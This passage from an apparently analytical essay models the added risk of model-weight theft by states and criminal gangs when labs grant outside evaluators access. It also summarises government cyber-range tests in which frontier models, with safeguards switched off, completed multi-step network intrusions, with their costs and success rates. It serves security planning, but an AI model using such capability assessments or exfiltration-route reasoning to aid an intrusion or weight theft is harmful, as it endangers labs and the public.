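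That share depends on how often each attacker tries. If the state is certain to try but the gang has only a one in four chance of trying, the gang's part of the rise falls to 0.7 points, below the state's. But there are more gangs than leading states. With five such gangs, each certain to try and acting independently, the 20 people raise the expected number of successful gangs by 0.14 and the chance that at least one succeeds from 83 to 86 per cent.

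### Which results survive a smaller *q*?

The range estimated from past spies and leaks was 0.001 to 0.1 per cent a year, with a middle estimate of 0.01 per cent. Here are the rises for the top state again. The baselines are unchanged, and *q* at the strong lab is always a tenth of its value at the other two.

| *q* at the weak and middling labs | Rise at the weak lab | Rise at the middling lab | Rise at the strong lab |
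|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0 points | 4.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.001% | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The peak in the middle survives in every row, because it depends on how much *q* falls from one lab to the next and not on how high it starts. The small rise at the weak lab survives as well. Criminals also remain the larger part of the added risk at the weak lab, provided that their *q* is more than about a seventh of the state's. (Their existing routes fail seven times as often, 70 per cent of the time compared with 10.)

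The increases are much smaller with the middle estimate. Twenty vetted people add a tenth of a percentage point at the middling lab, where nobody knows *b* to within 20 points, and the relative rise at the strong lab drops from 19 per cent to 0.4 per cent. "Every added person matters" is still true as arithmetic, but a lab would have trouble using it to justify refusing access. The 4.8-point rise is a fair warning about people who work from their own institutes' computers or keep a copy of the weights, but it poorly describes the risk from a small team of vetted evaluators working on the lab's premises.

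We can't confirm the peak from the historical record. Its cases come from different organisations in different decades, so they offer little evidence about how far *q* falls when a single lab tightens its security.

### If better controls lower *b* but not *q*

Suppose the strong lab has reduced the state's baseline to 5 per cent but has not reduced the risk from each person, so *q* is still 0.5 per cent. The 20 people now add 9.1 points instead of 0.9, and the total risk is 14.1 per cent. The added risk now grows from 1.0 to 4.8 to 9.1 points across the three labs, with no peak. For the criminal group, if *q* stays at 0.2 per cent, adding the 20 people raises the chance of theft at the strong lab from 0.1 to 4.0 per cent, a fortyfold increase.

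The lab is still much safer than it was, with a total risk of 14.1 per cent, down from 91. But its next improvement should be to the controls on people, because cutting *q* from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent lowers the total risk by 8.1 percentage points at this lab, compared with 0.9 points at the weak one.

Some controls lower both kinds of risk. A hardware limit on outgoing data hinders any thief who has to move terabytes over the network, whether the thief got in through a software flaw or with a researcher's password. Faster patching of internet-facing servers mostly lowers *b*, because someone logged in as a researcher doesn't need to break in from outside. Controls on the lab's own network don't lower *q* for a researcher who keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere.

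### What AI tools do for weaker attackers

These tables assume a gang's skill is fixed. By late 2026 that assumption was doubtful, because AI models could do much of the technical work of an intrusion.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably by how long a human expert would need for them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, gives a February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models then exceeded both trends. AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for them to attack. In the May results, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small, undefended company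 network in six of ten attempts.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than the earlier network, and its builders didn't plant a way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

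An attack's cost matters as much as its success rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. RAND's amateur class, OC1, has up to $1,000 per operation, enough for five such runs, while OC3 has up to $1 million, enough for nearly 6,000. RAND points out that an additional attack costs a state far less than starting from scratch, because the state can reuse tools and infrastructure it has already paid for. A capable model gives a small group some of the same advantage, because the developer has already paid to develop the model's skills.

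Zero Energy was easier than a frontier lab in several ways:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards.
- No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
- One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network had no real users and no cloud services.
- The goal was to recover an administrator's scrambled password, so the models never had to get terabytes of data past a monitor.

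A setup error also let the models reach internal services directly, without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. This makes the test weaker evidence about *b*, which includes attacks that start from outside. It is more relevant to *q*, because a thief who has taken over a researcher's account also starts inside, though with a working login, which the models didn't have. In the earlier example, an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of taking over an account and a 10 per cent chance of getting from there to the weights. If an AI model raises the second chance to 30 per cent, *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, even though the researcher is as honest and careful as before.

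AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can do more than it observed. That is fair as a claim about the models' abilities, but an attacker using them against a defended lab might achieve less than the results show. AISI notes that such an attacker would need to get around the developer's safeguards, gain a foothold, and avoid or outpace the people watching the network.

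The safeguards may be the first of these obstacles to disappear. Anyone, including an attacker, can download an open model and run it without the developer's monitoring. AISI tested two leading open models on 70 of its shorter hacking tasks and found that they matched closed models released four and five months earlier. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models with skills like Astra's to appear during 2027.

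There is less evidence that AI lets gangs do what only the best states can. The AI security company Irregular tests whether models can find zero-days in real software and hardware. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a success rate of 39 per cent on "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved an "Elite" one. A model would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold if it could find and build zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A gang with free use of such a model would close one of the largest gaps between OC3 and OC5 in RAND's scores.

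States gain from AI as well. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC, in its annual review, expects hostile states to use AI to find and exploit old weaknesses at far greater scale, without new kinds of attack. But a state that already has a 90 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a weak lab can gain at most ten percentage points, while the gang can gain up to 70.

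If AI gave the gang the same odds as the state in each table, the 20 newcomers would add 1.0 point at the weak lab instead of 2.7, because the gang would usually succeed without them. They would add 4.8 points instead of 3.7 at the middling lab, and 0.9 instead of 0.2 at the strong lab, which is more than four times as much. The total risk would be higher at both the weak lab and the strong lab.

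A smaller change could either lower or raise the added risk. If AI raised the gang's baseline, *b*, at the middling lab from 5 to 25 per cent but didn't help it exploit people, the newcomers would add 2.9 points, down from 3.7. If *q* also rose, from 0.2 to 0.35 per cent, they would add 5.1 points. The Zero Energy result makes the second case more likely, since *b* and *q* both depend partly on the gang's ability to move through a network from the inside.

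### What the same tools do for defenders

Labs can use these models too. According to The Decoder, AISI treats the lag before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. A lab has longer than that to prepare its own systems, because it can use a new model on them before anyone outside has access.

But the lab has to act on what the model finds. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time from the discovery of a flaw to a confirmed way of exploiting it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expected in October 2025 that AI would reveal more flaws than people could sort through and fix. In The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*, he predicted a painful period for organisations that can't use AI well in their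 defence, but a much better position in the end. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive similarly questioned whether anyone would resolve the findings from the NCSC's planned AI agents, which would look for weaknesses and respond to attacks.

Frontier labs should be among the organisations that cope, since they have the models, the engineers and the money. Many of the institutes that want access are not among them; a university department, for example, is unlikely to patch its laptops within hours. AI tools may therefore raise *q* for researchers who connect from their own institutes, even while *b* falls at the lab. This strengthens the case for giving outsiders the lab's own computers.

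The added risk also depends on which defences the lab uses its AI to improve. For the middling lab facing the improved gang, the baseline *b* is 25 per cent and *q* is 0.35 per cent, so 20 newcomers bring the total risk to 30.1 per cent. If AI helps the lab find and fix enough flaws to halve *b*, the total falls to 18.4 per cent, but the newcomers' part rises from 5.1 to 5.9 percentage points. If the lab also uses AI to monitor the researchers' accounts closely enough to halve *q*, the newcomers' part falls to 3.0 points and the total to 15.5 per cent.

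There is no good public evidence on how these effects balance at a frontier lab. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no responders, and AISI said in May that it was working on active defences for its tests. Until there are results from tests with active defences, it would be rash to assume that defenders' AI cancels out the attackers'. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry were targets of AI-assisted attacks in late 2026. A lab deciding now how many people will have access through 2027 could sensibly calculate its risk from capable gangs twice, once using the gangs' current odds and once using a state's.

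### Whose theft does the most harm?

Adding up expected thefts counts a theft by a gang the same as a theft by a state. A lab that cares about harm should multiply the increase in each attacker's expected thefts by the damage that attacker would do, then add the results.

Which attacker adds more expected harm depends on *w*, the harm from the gang's theft divided by the harm from the state's. At the weak lab, the 20 newcomers add more expected harm through the gang than through the state if *w* is above 0.35. The threshold is about 1.3 at the middling lab and 4.7 at the strong one. If a gang's theft would be half as bad as a state's, the newcomers therefore add more expected harm through the gang at the weak lab and through the state at the other two.

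There are good reasons for a low *w*. A major state may have enough chips to run thousands of copies of the model for weapons work, surveillance or its own AI research, which a gang probably can't do. In its work on research secrets, RAND distinguishes two harms from theft: the loss of a technological lead and, in some cases, lower barriers to dangerous capabilities. The same distinction applies to weights, and a gang that steals them is unlikely to reduce the lead much unless it sells them to a rival.

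A gang may cause more harm than a state by letting the weights spread, because it has less reason to guard its copy. If the gang has a 20 per cent chance of publishing the weights, and publication would do five times the harm of the state's theft, the expected harm from publication alone equals that of the state's theft. That makes *w* 1 before counting anything else the gang might do.

The factor of five is a guess, and it depends on the model. If open models will have the same skills in four or five months, publishing the weights mostly makes the harm from those skills happen sooner. Publishing the weights would be worse if the model were far ahead of the open ones, or if it were a version without safeguards that a lab keeps for research.

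The added risk also depends on the number of attackers, but not always in proportion. Suppose three states each have an independent 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from the middling lab, and each of 20 newcomers gives each state the 0.5 per cent chance used above. The chance that at least one state succeeds rises from 87.5 to 90.7 per cent, a relative rise of about 4 per cent. The expected number of successful states rises by nearly 10 per cent, from 1.50 to 1.64.

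If the main harm is that the weights become public, thefts after the first publication add little, so the right measure is the chance that at least one attacker who would publish the weights succeeds. If the harm is that more governments can build a certain weapon, each new holder adds to the harm, and the expected number of thieves is a better measure. A lab that mainly fears losing its lead to one particular country can ignore both measures and use that country's *b* and *q*, plus the chance that another thief passes the weights to that country.
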